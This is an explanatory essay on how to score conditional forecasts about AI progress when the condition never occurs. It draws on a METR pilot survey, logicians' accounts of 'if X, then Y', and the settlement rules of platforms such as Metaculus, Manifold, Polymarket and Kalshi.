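# Scoring conditional AI forecasts when the condition never occurs

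## What is a conditional forecast, and why is a condition that never occurs a problem?

A conditional forecast is a prediction that applies only if some other event happens. For example, a doctor might put a patient's chance of recovery at 80% if the patient has an operation, or an economist might expect a recession if the price of oil doubles. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often conditional, because people who disagree about where the technology is going can sometimes agree on what would change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that forecasters build their work around conditional questions and that governments set observable triggers for rethinking their plans, such as an AI system completing a multiweek software project by itself. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report,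 under the direction of human researchers.) The report also finds that the field lacks the resolved forecasts that would show whose probabilities deserve trust. Conditional forecasts can make that shortage worse, because when the condition never occurs, it is unclear whether the forecaster was right, wrong or neither.

The condition, X, is the event in the "if" part of the forecast, and the outcome, Y, is the event in the "then" part. Each has its own deadline. When forecasters choose X because they think it warns of Y, X is called an indicator, or signpost. An indicator fires when it meets its stated threshold before its deadline.

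Take a forecaster who says: if an AI system passes evaluation E by the end of 2027, a serious incident follows by the end of 2029. Suppose that everyone has agreed what counts as passing E and what counts as serious. Three probabilities describe what this forecaster believes:

- p, the chance that X occurs, is 0.20.
- q, the chance of Y if X occurs, is 0.50.
- r, the chance of Y if X does not occur, is 0.10.

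Together they fix the overall chance of an incident, which is an average of q and r weighted by how likely X is:

P(Y) = pq + (1 − p)r = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18

The conditional forecast is q alone. Someone who hears "50%" and forgets the "if" will think the forecaster is nearly three times as worried as they really are.

### Four results, two claims

A forecast like this usually contains two claims, which people conflate. The first is that Y follows X with probability q, and the second is that X gives warning of Y, so anyone monitoring E will know to expect the incident. The four possible results count differently as evidence for each claim.

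| Result | Probability | "Y follows X" | "X gives warning of Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | Evidence for | Evidence for |
| X without Y | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | Evidence against | Evidence against: a false alarm |
| Y without X | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | No test | Evidence against: a missed incident |
| Neither | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | No test | Weak evidence for: no alarm, no incident |

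We can test q only if a system passes E. An incident without X tells us nothing about q, although it is the worst result for anyone who relied on E for warning. The forecaster gives an incident a total probability of 0.18, of which 0.08 is for the case where no system has passed E, so by these numbers E would give no warning of four incidents in nine. By far the most likely result is that neither event happens, which would be evidence about r and some evidence about p, but no evidence about q.

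If 2027 ends and no system has passed E, everyone will know in January 2028 that q can never be tested, but r has a later deadline and stays open for another two years. The order of events matters too. If the incident came first and a system passed E afterwards, both events would have happened, but the incident would not have "followed". The running example assumes that X, if it happens, happens before the incident.

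### Putting a number on accuracy

Even when X occurs, a single case cannot show that 50% was the right probability. Forecasters therefore average scores over many questions. They calculate each score from the probability and the result using a formula called a scoring rule, and two such rules are standard.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose X has failed and we are scoring the forecaster's r of 0.10. The score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if no incident occurs and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if one does.

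The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and closer to zero is better. With the same r and natural logarithms, the forecaster scores ln 0.90 = −0.11 if there is no incident and ln 0.10 = −2.30 if there is one. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but the log score is minus infinity.

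Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and result, without squaring it, is not proper. A forecaster who believes 0.10 and reports 0.10 expects a distance of 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18. Reporting zero lowers the expected distance to 0.10, so this rule rewards forecasters for hiding their doubt. Under the Brier score, the honest report has an expected score of 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.09, and reporting zero raises it to 0.10, which is worse. In general, someone who believes b and reports f expects a Brier score of b(1 − b) + (f − b)², which is lowest only when f = b.

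### A real case: the 2025 pilot on AI research

In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight "experts", who had experience of AI research or of forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting platform. They gave probabilities for a sharp acceleration in AI progress, first with no condition and then assuming that AI systems had reached various levels of research ability by 2027.

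The outcome was that before 2029 there would be a two-year period in which "effective compute" grew by at least as large a factor as it had over the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, roughly a threefold acceleration. Effective compute combines bigger computers with better algorithms. Its growth from one model to a later one is the factor by which developers would have had to scale up computing power to match the later model's performance using the earlier model's algorithms. For example, a model trained with twice the compute, on algorithms that need half as much for the same result, counts as a fourfold increase. Under the question's terms, a hypothetical panel of experts would decide when two models perform equally well by weighing their relative economic value.

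With no condition, the experts' median probability of the acceleration was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. On the condition that AI systems do better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought that a score above human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day, would give them little information. The experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts reached a consensus that AI can replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

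The RE-Bench answer follows from the formula for P(Y). If p is close to 1, P(Y) is already close to q, so learning that X has occurred barely changes anyone's forecast. One participant called the RE-Bench threshold "very likely" to be met, and another put the probability at 50% or more. Another participant gave a different reason, that the benchmark leaves out novelty and open-ended planning. This amounts to saying that q and r are about the same, which can also make an indicator useless on its own.

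METR concluded that observing whether AI becomes competitive on month-long projects resolves most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. If the condition is met, the gap between their medians does shrink, from 12 points to 2.5. If it is not met, the gap probably grows. For illustration, assume that both groups put p at 0.25 and that each group's medians can be treated as one person's beliefs, although they need not fit together so neatly. Then r is about 20% for the experts and 5% for the superforecasters, a gap of 15 points. The agreement that made the pilot worth citing is therefore entirely in q, which goes untested if no AI system becomes competitive on such projects.

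The agreement is also fragile. The experts' half-point rise is a shift in the median of eight people, only one of whom had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the 18% forecast, which assumed month-long projects, to "forecasters" in general, but that was the superforecasters' figure, and the experts' forecast barely changed under the same assumption.

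The pilot then asked participants for the chance of extreme societal events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, both with no condition and on the condition that the acceleration had happened. The acceleration, which was the outcome in the earlier forecast, was now the condition. With no condition, the experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained when participants assumed the acceleration had happened. A superforecaster who gives the acceleration an 8% chance should expect a 92% chance that the forecasts conditional on it will never be tested.

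### Where the pilot's conditions stand in late 2026

The RE-Bench condition has probably been met in substance. Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described agents as ahead of people on two-hour research-engineering tasks and behind on eight-hour ones. By September, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cited a developer's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, beat human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours. The pilot's threshold was a benchmark score of 1.4, so a result in hours can't strictly settle whether the condition was met, but few forecasters would refuse to count it as met for that reason.

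The condition on month-long projects has not been met. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the result as about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is a little over two doublings away, so a naive extrapolation reaches it in the middle of 2027. The deadline in METR's summary of the pilot is "by 2027", and whether that means the start or the end of the year could decide whether the condition counts as met.

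The condition requires the projects to be open-ended as well as long, and models do worse on open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. It is also unclear who would certify that the condition had been met. In a July note on measuring AI's ability to optimise, METR (2026) observed that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or only one at 8 or 40 hours. Showing that AI beats people at month-long projects would require a baseline from people who had spent a month on them.

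The expert-panel condition looks even further from being met. The same note cites an Anthropic staff survey in which 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it. The survey concerned one model, which has since been overtaken, and its respondents were not the pilot's panel, but 4 of 18 is far from consensus.

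Meanwhile, the outcome may be getting closer even without its indicator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the central estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that a measure of how well OpenAI's base models predict the company's own code has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

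Neither figure measures the pilot's outcome. The twofold estimate uses a later baseline than 2018 to 2024, and the pilot's designers deliberately avoided using text prediction as a measure because it misses improvements made after a model's initial training. But if the threefold acceleration arrives before 2029, and no AI system has beaten researchers at month-long projects by the deadline, Y will have happened without X. The 18% and the 20.5% would remain untested, and the month-long project would have failed as a warning sign.

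### What to do with an untested q

In the running example, if 2027 ends with no system having passed E, the scorer still has to enter something beside the forecaster's 50%, even if it is a blank.

One option is free credit, which marks the forecast as correct because nothing contradicted it and gives it a Brier score of 0, the best possible. Elementary logic has a similar convention, in which "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. Free credit is a bad scoring rule because forecasters can earn excellent scores by making wild claims about conditions that are unlikely to occur. The forecaster in the example, who honestly reports a belief of 50%, has an expected score of 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Now suppose a rival picks a condition with a 2% chance of occurring and forecasts a 95% chance of disaster if it does, when the true chance is 50%. The rival's expected score is 0.45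 when the condition occurs but only 0.009 overall, less than a fifth of the honest forecaster's.

The opposite mistake is automatic blame, which treats a forecast as failed if its condition never occurs and gives it the worst Brier score, 1. The forecaster in the example then has an expected score of 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85, far worse than the 0.25 anyone can get on an ordinary question by answering 50%. Yet the forecaster said from the start that X would probably not occur, and that judgement looks sound when it doesn't. Automatic blame also pushes forecasters towards conditions that are nearly certain to occur, like the RE-Bench one, from which nobody learns much.

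Forecasting platforms mostly void the question instead, returning the stakes or giving no score. This is fairer to the forecaster, but it leaves the conditional forecast q untested. If the condition's probability p is 0.20, that will happen four times in five.

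## Is "if X, then Y" true, false or neither when X does not happen?

Voiding a forecast after its condition fails is reasonable if there is nothing left to score, but it discards a result if the claim "if X, then Y" is still true or false. Logicians have argued about this since Gottlob Frege included a simple rule for "if" in his new logic in 1879. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), which the philosopher Dorothy Edgington revised in June 2025, still describes the subject as highly controversial. Almost everyone agrees that the claim is true if X and Y both happen, and false if X happens without Y. The dispute is about the case where X does not happen, which has a probability of 80% in the running example.

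Two claims about AI help to test the answers. Suppose a company keeps the weights of a popular model (the numbers that make up the trained system) on its own servers, and people make these predictions in January:

- If the company publishes the weights by the end of June, outsiders will be running their own copies by the end of July.
- If the company publishes the weights by the end of June, every bank in the world will have closed by the end of July.

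If June ends and the company has published nothing, most people would still call the claim about copies well founded and the claim about banks unfounded. But both claims have the same condition, so anyone who judges a conditional only by whether X happened must treat them alike.

The table applies five readings of "if X, then Y" to the running example, where p is 0.20, q is 0.50 and r is 0.10. The "honest report" is the number this forecaster should give if the scorer will use that reading.

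| Reading | Value when X fails | Honest report | Brier score of that report when X fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | True (1) | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| "X and Y" | False (0) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Called-off bet | None | 0.50 | No score |
| Jeffrey value | q, here 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearest worlds | True or false, depending on what would have happened | 0.26, on assumptions given below | 0.55 if true, 0.07 if false |

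### Marking every untested claim true, or every one false

The material conditional is the convention from elementary logic that resembles free credit. It makes the claim false only if X happens without Y, so the claim's probability is

1 − p(1 − q) = 1 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90

Most of that 0.90 comes from the chance that there is no pass on evaluation E. Even if an incident after a pass were impossible (q = 0), the claim would still have an 80% chance of being true. If news halved p to 0.10 and left q unchanged, the claim's probability would rise to 0.95, although nobody had learned anything about the link between X and Y.

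There is still a serious argument for reading "if X, then Y" as a material conditional. Suppose you know only that at least one of the two balls in a bag is red. You can infer that if the first ball isn't red, the second is. You have ruled out only the case where neither ball is red, and that seems to be enough. If the conditional asserted anything more, the inference would be unsafe. The material conditional causes little trouble in mathematics, where people usually reason from certainties.

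Reading "if X, then Y" as a material conditional goes wrong when X is merely unlikely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sue has a 10% chance of getting a job offer, and a 10% chance of declining it if she gets it. On the material reading, "if Sue gets the offer, she will decline it" is 91% likely. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, imagined a true-or-false opinion survey with the statement that if the Chinese enter the Vietnam war, the United States will use nuclear weapons. Being sure that the Chinese will stay out isn't enough reason to answer "true".

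The philosopher Paul Grice defended the material conditional by separating what is true from what is helpful to say. If someone tells you "you won't eat those and live" about a plate of wholesome mushrooms, and you leave them alone, the statement was true but it misled you. On this view, the claim about banks is also true, just misleading. Edgington replies that the problem lies in what people believe as well as in what they say. You can be sure that your friend won't eat the mushrooms and still reject "if you eat them, you will die". Grice's defence also doesn't help a scorer, who would have to mark the claim about banks true however misleading it was.

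The opposite policy is to read the forecast as "X and Y", which has a probability of pq, or 0.10. Hardly anyone defends this as the meaning of "if", but a scorer who records "predicted an incident, no incident happened" is using it unintentionally. Both claims about the weights then count as false, so the forecaster is again blamed automatically when X does not happen.

In *The Logic of Conditionals* (Adams, 1965), the philosopher Ernest Adams explained what is wrong with both policies by asking when someone would be justified in betting on "if X, then Y". Requiring that the bet will probably win is too strict, because it can't win unless X happens. Requiring only that it probably won't lose would justify silly bets, such as one made in 1965 that the Chinese would plant rice paddies on the moon if they landed there first. Adams suggested instead that the bet is justified if it is much more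 likely to win than to lose, however likely it is that neither happens. In the running example, the chances of winning and losing are 0.10 each, so the bet is even and the right probability for "if X, then Y" is 50%.

### A bet that is off

The Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti had reached a similar view in 1936. *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) explains that he gave conditionals three possible values: true if X and Y both happen, false if X happens without Y, and void if X does not happen. People already treat conditional questions this way. Someone without children will write "not applicable" on a form with the question "if you have children, how many?"

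The probability of such a claim can't be the chance that it turns out true, which is only 0.10. It is the chance that the claim is true given that it is true or false at all:

pq ÷ [pq + p(1 − q)] = 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.50

This equals q because p cancels out. Under Adams's thesis, people should accept "if X, then Y" to the degree that they think Y likely given X, which fits how people talk about uncertain conditionals. Adams and Stalnaker both treated the thesis as a starting point, but *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) derives it from de Finetti's three values and the idea that probabilities are fair betting odds.

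On de Finetti's reading, "if X, then Y" is neither true nor false when X does not happen, so there is nothing to score and voiding the forecast is more than a convenience. But this makes both claims about the weights void, so they can differ only in the probabilities people gave them beforehand. The reading also has logical drawbacks, since even "if X and Z happen, X happens" is not true when X does not happen.

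Combining conditionals causes a worse problem. Forecasters often issue a conditional pair, which is two forecasts of the same outcome, one if X occurs and one if it does not. Suppose someone combines a pair into a single prediction: "if a system passes E, an incident follows, and if none does, there is no incident". One half will be void because its condition does not occur, so under de Finetti's rule for "and" the combined prediction can be false but never true. Its probability is therefore zero, even for a forecaster who is 99% sure of each half. A platform that uses this reading should score the two halves separately.

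### Filling the gap with q

Another way to finish the truth table is to give the claim the value q when X fails. The logician Richard Jeffrey developed this idea, as did Bas van Fraassen, and Stalnaker later worked on it with Jeffrey. The claim's expected value is then

pq × 1 + p(1 − q) × 0 + (1 − p) × q = pq + q − pq = q

With the running example's numbers, this is 0.10 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.50. If p were 0.01, it would be 0.005 + 0 + 0.495, which is still 0.50.

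The reason is easiest to see with a ticket that pays $1 if X and Y both happen, pays nothing if X happens without Y, and is refunded if X does not happen. If p is the probability of X, q is the probability of Y given X, and c is the ticket's fair price, the buyer expects pq from the payout and (1 − p)c from the refund. So c = pq + (1 − p)c, which gives c = q. Someone who paid q for the ticket therefore gets the same amount from a refund as from a settlement at q. To that extent, using the Jeffrey value, which settles the ticket at q when X does not happen, is equivalent to de Finetti's called-off bet, which refunds the price.

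This reading separates the two claims about the weights, giving the claim about copies a value close to 1 and the claim about banks a value close to 0. The reading also has some support from the two psychology experiments in *Evidence for the Jeffrey Table*, in which participants judged conditionals whose "if" part was false. When participants had relevant knowledge of the conditional probability, they tended to base their credibility ratings on it.

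The scorer has to decide whose q to use. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) argues that the claim cannot be objectively true or false when X fails, and that its value then comes from mentally assuming X and judging Y. Different people will do this differently. If the scorer uses the forecaster's own q, the Brier score is (q − q)² = 0 whenever X fails, whatever the forecast was. The forecaster in the running example again gets free credit, with the same expected score of 0.05. Someone who gave the claim about banks a 95% chance would also get a perfect score. The Jeffrey value can separate good forecasts from bad ones only if q comes from somewhere else, such as a market price or an estimate based on comparable cases.

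Bundled conditionals also remain awkward. The prediction about E that had a probability of zero under de Finetti's rule now gets q(1 − r) = 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, which seems sensible. But the same multiplication fails when a prize is in one of two urns and you may pick only one. The claim that the left urn wins if you pick it gets 0.50, and so does the same claim about the right urn, so the two together get 0.25. They should get zero, because only one urn holds the prize. The mistake comes from giving a conditional the same value in every case where its condition fails. If you pick the left urn and lose, you know that the right urn would have won, so the claim about the right urn should get 1 rather than 0.50.

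### Asking what would have happened

The example of the urns suggests that a conditional can be right or wrong even if nobody tests it, and people often talk as if it can. In another of Edgington's examples, you warn someone that they will get hurt if they go into a building. They look sceptical but stay outside, and the roof collapses. You tell them, "You see, if you had gone in you would have got hurt," and you would not accept that your warning was void.

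In Stalnaker's theory, "if X, then Y" is true when Y happens in the possible world where X happens and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. David Lewis gave a similar account of counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would have happened, but required Y to hold in all the nearest worlds where X happens. Lewis accepted the material conditional for ordinary "if... then" statements, but a scorer who wants to know whether a forecast was any good after X has not happened is asking about a counterfactual. The two claims about the weights get the results most people would want, because in the nearest world where the company publishes, outsiders are soon running copies and the banks are open.

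Claims with a middling probability are much harder. Suppose you will draw one straw from 100, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. Consider the claim that if your straw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm. Only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm, so the claim should be 10% likely. But if you draw a 10 cm straw, the most similar world in which it is longer is one where it measures 11 cm. On Stalnaker's theory, the claim therefore seems to be true in those 90 cases as well as when you draw the 11 cm straw, which makes it 91% likely.

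Evaluations with a pass mark have the same problem. Suppose half the probability of passing E comes from systems that barely pass, after which the chance of an incident is 20%, and half from systems that pass easily, after which it is 80%. Then q is still 50%. But if every system fails, then in the nearest world with a pass, a system barely passed. The probability that the claim is true becomes 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.26. A forecaster who expects this reading should report 26%, even though the forecaster's beliefs have not changed.

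Lewis's version is stricter still, because the claim is false if Y doesn't happen in even one of the nearest worlds where X happens. When q is 50%, there is usually at least one such world, so the claim is false nearly every time X doesn't happen, and its probability falls to about 0.10, the same as for "X and Y". Stalnaker later allowed that when several worlds are equally near and Y happens in only some of them, the claim has no truth value. Many forecasts would then be neither true nor false, and the scorer would have to compare imaginary worlds to find that out.

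### Why q is not the chance that something is true

Most forecasters would like a rule that marks every conditional true or false and makes q the honest report. The running example shows why this is hard. The probabilities of the four possible results are 0.10 for X and Y, 0.10 for X without Y, 0.08 for Y without X, and 0.72 for neither. The claim must be true in the first case and false in the second, so the scorer can choose only how to mark the other two. Depending on that choice, the probability that the claim is marked true is 0.10, 0.18, 0.82 or 0.90, none of which equals the q of 0.50.

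A scorer could make the chance of a "true" 0.50 by tossing a coin whenever X fails and marking the claim true on heads, since 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.50. But this works only for people whose q is 50%. For someone with the same p and a q of 70%, the chance of a "true" is 0.14 + 0.40 = 0.54. Lewis proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no single proposition has a probability equal to P(Y|X) for everyone, whatever they believe. *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis, 1986) extends the proof to meet several objections.

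The core of the argument is short. Suppose there were such a proposition, and call it C. Its probability can be split according to whether Y happens:

P(C) = P(C|Y) × P(Y) + P(C|not Y) × P(not Y)

Someone who learns that Y happens is certain of Y whether or not X happens. Their probability of Y given X is 1, so P(C|Y) = 1. For someone who learns that Y does not happen, the probability of Y given X is 0, so P(C|not Y) = 0. Therefore P(C) = P(Y), which is 0.18 in the running example. But C was supposed to have a probability of q, which is 0.50. P(Y) and q can be equal only if X makes no difference to the chance of Y, in which case X is worthless as an indicator.

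The proof does not apply to De Finetti's reading because a claim that can be void does not obey the rule for splitting probabilities in the proof's first line, as *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* points out. It does not apply to the Jeffrey value because that value depends on the believer. When someone learns Y, their q changes, and so does the value they give the claim in the cases where X fails. Neither is an ordinary proposition with one truth value for everybody, and Edgington (1986) argued that it is a mistake to treat conditionals as ordinary propositions.

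The proof assumes that Adams's thesis still applies to people's beliefs after they learn something for certain. Van Fraassen (2024), in *Probabilities of Conditionals*, rejects this assumption with the example of a wet match that nobody strikes. You can think it fairly likely that nobody strikes the match and that it is not the case that it will burn if struck. But if you became certain of this, the probability of a strike would be zero, so the probability of burning given a strike would be undefined. Lewis, for a different reason, accepted at least for the sake of argument that ordinary people should stop just short of certainty, and he proved a version of the result for them too.

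Conditionals can also remain true or false when X fails if the proposition they express may vary from person to person, a possibility that Lewis said the proofs do not rule out. *Sequence and Consequence* (2024) describes how van Fraassen constructed such propositions in 1976, for conditionals whose "if" part does not itself contain a conditional. His method uses endless sequences of possible worlds. In effect, if X fails, you keep drawing worlds at random, weighted by one person's probabilities, until you reach one where X happens, and then check whether Y happens there. The chance that it does is exactly q. A scorer using this method would need a separate lottery for each forecaster, weighted by that forecaster's beliefs, and the draw would add no information about whether passing E leads to an incident.

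## What do forecasting platforms do when the condition fails?

A platform can settle a forecast of "if X, then Y" without deciding what "if" means, as long as everyone knows beforehand what they will get if X doesn't happen. Some platforms give no score or return the stakes, some pay out at a price, and on others the person who bet on Y loses.

### Metaculus scores the branch that happened

Forecasters on Metaculus give probabilities and earn points for accuracy, with no money at stake. The site builds a conditional pair from two yes-or-no questions, a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the outcome). In the example Metaculus (2023) used to introduce the format, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the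 child a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not.

If Bing misses the threshold and Alphabet falls anyway, Metaculus ignores the 56% and scores the 44% like any other forecast on a question that resolved "yes". Metaculus calculates points with a logarithmic rule, but the Brier score for the 44% would be (0.44 − 1)² = 0.31.

Someone who forecasts both branches of a pair always gets a score, whereas a single conditional forecast is scored only if its condition occurs. But if p is 0.20, the pair's score will be for r four times in five, so a forecaster with a sensible r and an absurd q will usually look good.

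The pair also distinguishes forecasters whose other forecasts are identical, which was one of Metaculus's reasons for creating it. In the running example, the forecaster gives X a probability of 0.20 and Y a probability of 0.18. A sceptic who thinks evaluation E has nothing to do with incidents could give the same two probabilities but would put both q and r at 0.18, so the two forecasters' disagreement would show only in the pair.

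Before the 2024 US election, the Metaculus user NMorri asked whether Kamala Harris would win the presidency if Josh Shapiro became the Democratic vice-presidential nominee, and whether she would win if he did not. The 26 forecasters settled on 55% for both branches, so they thought the choice made no difference. Harris picked Tim Walz, so Metaculus annulled the "if yes" branch. It scored the other branch as a "no" when she lost.

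In the other pair, Metaculus asked whether the Democrats would win if Joe Biden announced before July 15 that he was dropping out. The forecasts were 48% if he did and 39% if he did not. Biden withdrew on July 21, after the deadline, so Metaculus annulled the 48% forecast and scored the 39% forecast, although the Democrats had a different candidate in the election.

Metaculus has since extended the format to outcomes that are numbers or dates, such as the year of the first landing on Mars. The condition must still be a yes-or-no question, because its answer determines which branch Metaculus annuls.

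### Manifold reverses the trades

Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money called mana. A YES share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.50 implies a probability of about 50%. For years, anyone could open a market on "if X, will Y happen?" and promise to resolve it as N/A (not applicable) if X failed.

An N/A resolution is supposed to leave everyone where they would be if the market had never existed. According to its FAQ, Manifold returns the mana that people spent in the market and takes back the profits of anyone who sold early. If they have already spent those profits, their balance can go negative.

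*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (Bailey, 2025) explains why this clawback would be a serious problem with real money. You pay €50 for 100 shares at €0.50. Other traders come to agree with you, the price rises to €0.75, and you sell for €75. You withdraw the money and spend your €25 profit. Then the condition fails, and the platform has to recover €25 from someone who may never log in again. The platform can avoid this only by stopping traders from withdrawing or reusing their profits until everyone knows whether X has happened, which makes trading less attractive.

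Clawbacks matter less with play money, although the Manifold user dreev observes in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that they always surprise people. In 2024, Manifold decided to offer cash prizes. It explained in *Why pivot* that it would have to treat mana as a liability, so a trader who cashed out before an N/A resolution could now cost the company real money. Citing this abuse, Manifold announced that creators could no longer resolve markets as N/A in typical cases. It suggested that they instead create a multiple-choice market with the four combinations of X and Y as options.

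Manifold still allows only moderators and staff to resolve a market as N/A, and it tells creators in its FAQ not to open a market expecting that outcome. Under its guide for moderators, N/A is a last resort for unclear markets, used when the creator will not resolve the market and three moderators cannot all agree on the result. A creator who asks "if X, will Y happen?" can therefore no longer promise traders their money back if X does not happen.

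Cancellation also gives dishonest creators a way out. In dreev's example, someone opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on YES. When no aliens come, the creator starts an argument about whether "aliens" meant extraterrestrials, and then proposes N/A as the fair compromise. The creator would have kept the winnings if aliens had landed, so the people who bet on NO took a risk with no chance of a reward. dreev makes an exception for markets whose rules specify in advance when they will resolve as N/A. That covers an honest conditional market, provided that the creator cannot influence or reinterpret the condition. (If the market's own price determines whether X happens, cancellation can also bias the price.)

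### Polymarket and Kalshi usually pay someone

Polymarket, where people trade tokens for real money, has no general rule for voiding a market when a condition fails. Under its standard terms, it pays $1 for each winning token and nothing for a losing one, and each market's own rules cover unusual cases. Anyone who wants a conditional market there has to specify what happens if the condition fails.

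The token design makes a true refund difficult. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes how a trader deposits collateral and receives one token for each possible outcome. When the result is known, the system sets a payout for each type of token. Two people with the same token get the same payout, even if one paid $0.20 and the other paid $0.80. The system can divide a dollar between YES and NO, but it cannot return what each trader paid.

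Polymarket sometimes divides the dollar equally. According to Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3*, a 50-50 settlement is for markets that nobody can resolve objectively, and disagreement alone does not justify one. The company also pays refunds at its discretion. Polymarket Guide's *Refunds* cites a market on whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear a case about conversion therapy, which Polymarket posted hours after the court had already agreed. These refunds usually go to the losing side while the winners keep their payouts, so they do not reverse any trades. Refunds are for faulty markets, and a market is not faulty just because its condition did not occur.

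Sports betting has the most developed rules for failed conditions, because a question like "will this player score?" contains an unstated "if they play". Under Polymarket's *Sports Contract Rules*, its US exchange settles a contract on a cancelled game at $0.50 if there is no make-up game. Someone who paid $0.80 for the favourite loses $0.30, and whoever took the other side gains it. If a team withdraws, the exchange treats the opponent as the winner.

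Kalshi, another US exchange, often settles at a price. For example, it runs markets on whether a particular golfer will make the cut. If the golfer withdraws before teeing off, Kalshi settles the market at the last fair price, which it determines at its sole discretion. A rule change that Kalshi filed with its regulator gives it a similar power when missing data make the result impossible to determine. Settling at a fair price amounts to using the Jeffrey value, with q taken from the market instead of the forecaster.

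Both companies also sell "combos", which combine several predictions into one bet. Kalshi's *Combos* says that a combo pays the product of its parts' settlement values. If one part settles at $0.70 because a player never entered the game, and two others settle at $1, the combo pays $0.70. On Polymarket, according to the data platform Dune, the YES side of a combo pays only if every part wins. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Launches Parlay-Style Combos Ahead of Football Season* reports that the company's US combos, introduced in August 2026, can have two to ten parts. A combo of "a system passes E" and "an incident follows" would lose if no system passed, which matches the reading of a conditional as "X and Y".

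To compare the rules, suppose a trader paid $0.60 for a share in "if X, then Y", and the price had risen to $0.70 by the time X failed.

| Rule when X fails | Trader receives | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of the purchase price | $0.60 | $0 |
| Last fair price | $0.70 | +$0.10 |
| Even split | $0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Bet loses, as in a combo | $0 | −$0.60 |

A combo would normally cost much less than $0.60 because its price allows for the chance that X fails. Of these rules, only the refund leaves the trader with nothing to gain or lose from X failing, so it seems the natural choice for a conditional forecast, but it has a less obvious drawback.

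### Why a wrong price can survive

Suppose a share in the running example's forecast trades at $0.50 and is refunded if X fails, and a well-informed trader believes q is 0.70.

If X occurs, the trader expects a profit of 0.70 − 0.50 = $0.20. If X fails, the profit is zero. The expected profit is therefore 0.20p. But buying the share ties up $0.50, and if it stays tied up for four years when it could have earned 5% simple interest, the trader gives up

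0.50 × 0.05 × 4 = $0.10

The trade is worthwhile only if 0.20p is greater than 0.10, so p must be above 0.50. In a market with no condition, the same 20-point error would be worth correcting because the trader would expect to gain the full $0.20.

With the running example's p of 0.20, the trader expects to gain $0.04 but gives up $0.10. Even someone certain that an incident would follow a pass would expect to gain only 0.20 × 0.50 = $0.10, which is just enough to break even. The price could therefore stay at $0.50 for years, no matter how much anyone knew about q.

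If the platform returned the money as soon as X failed, two years before the deadline for Y, the trader would give up only $0.05 in that case, and the required p would fall to one third. But at a p of 0.20, anyone whose q was below 0.80 would still lose money on the trade.

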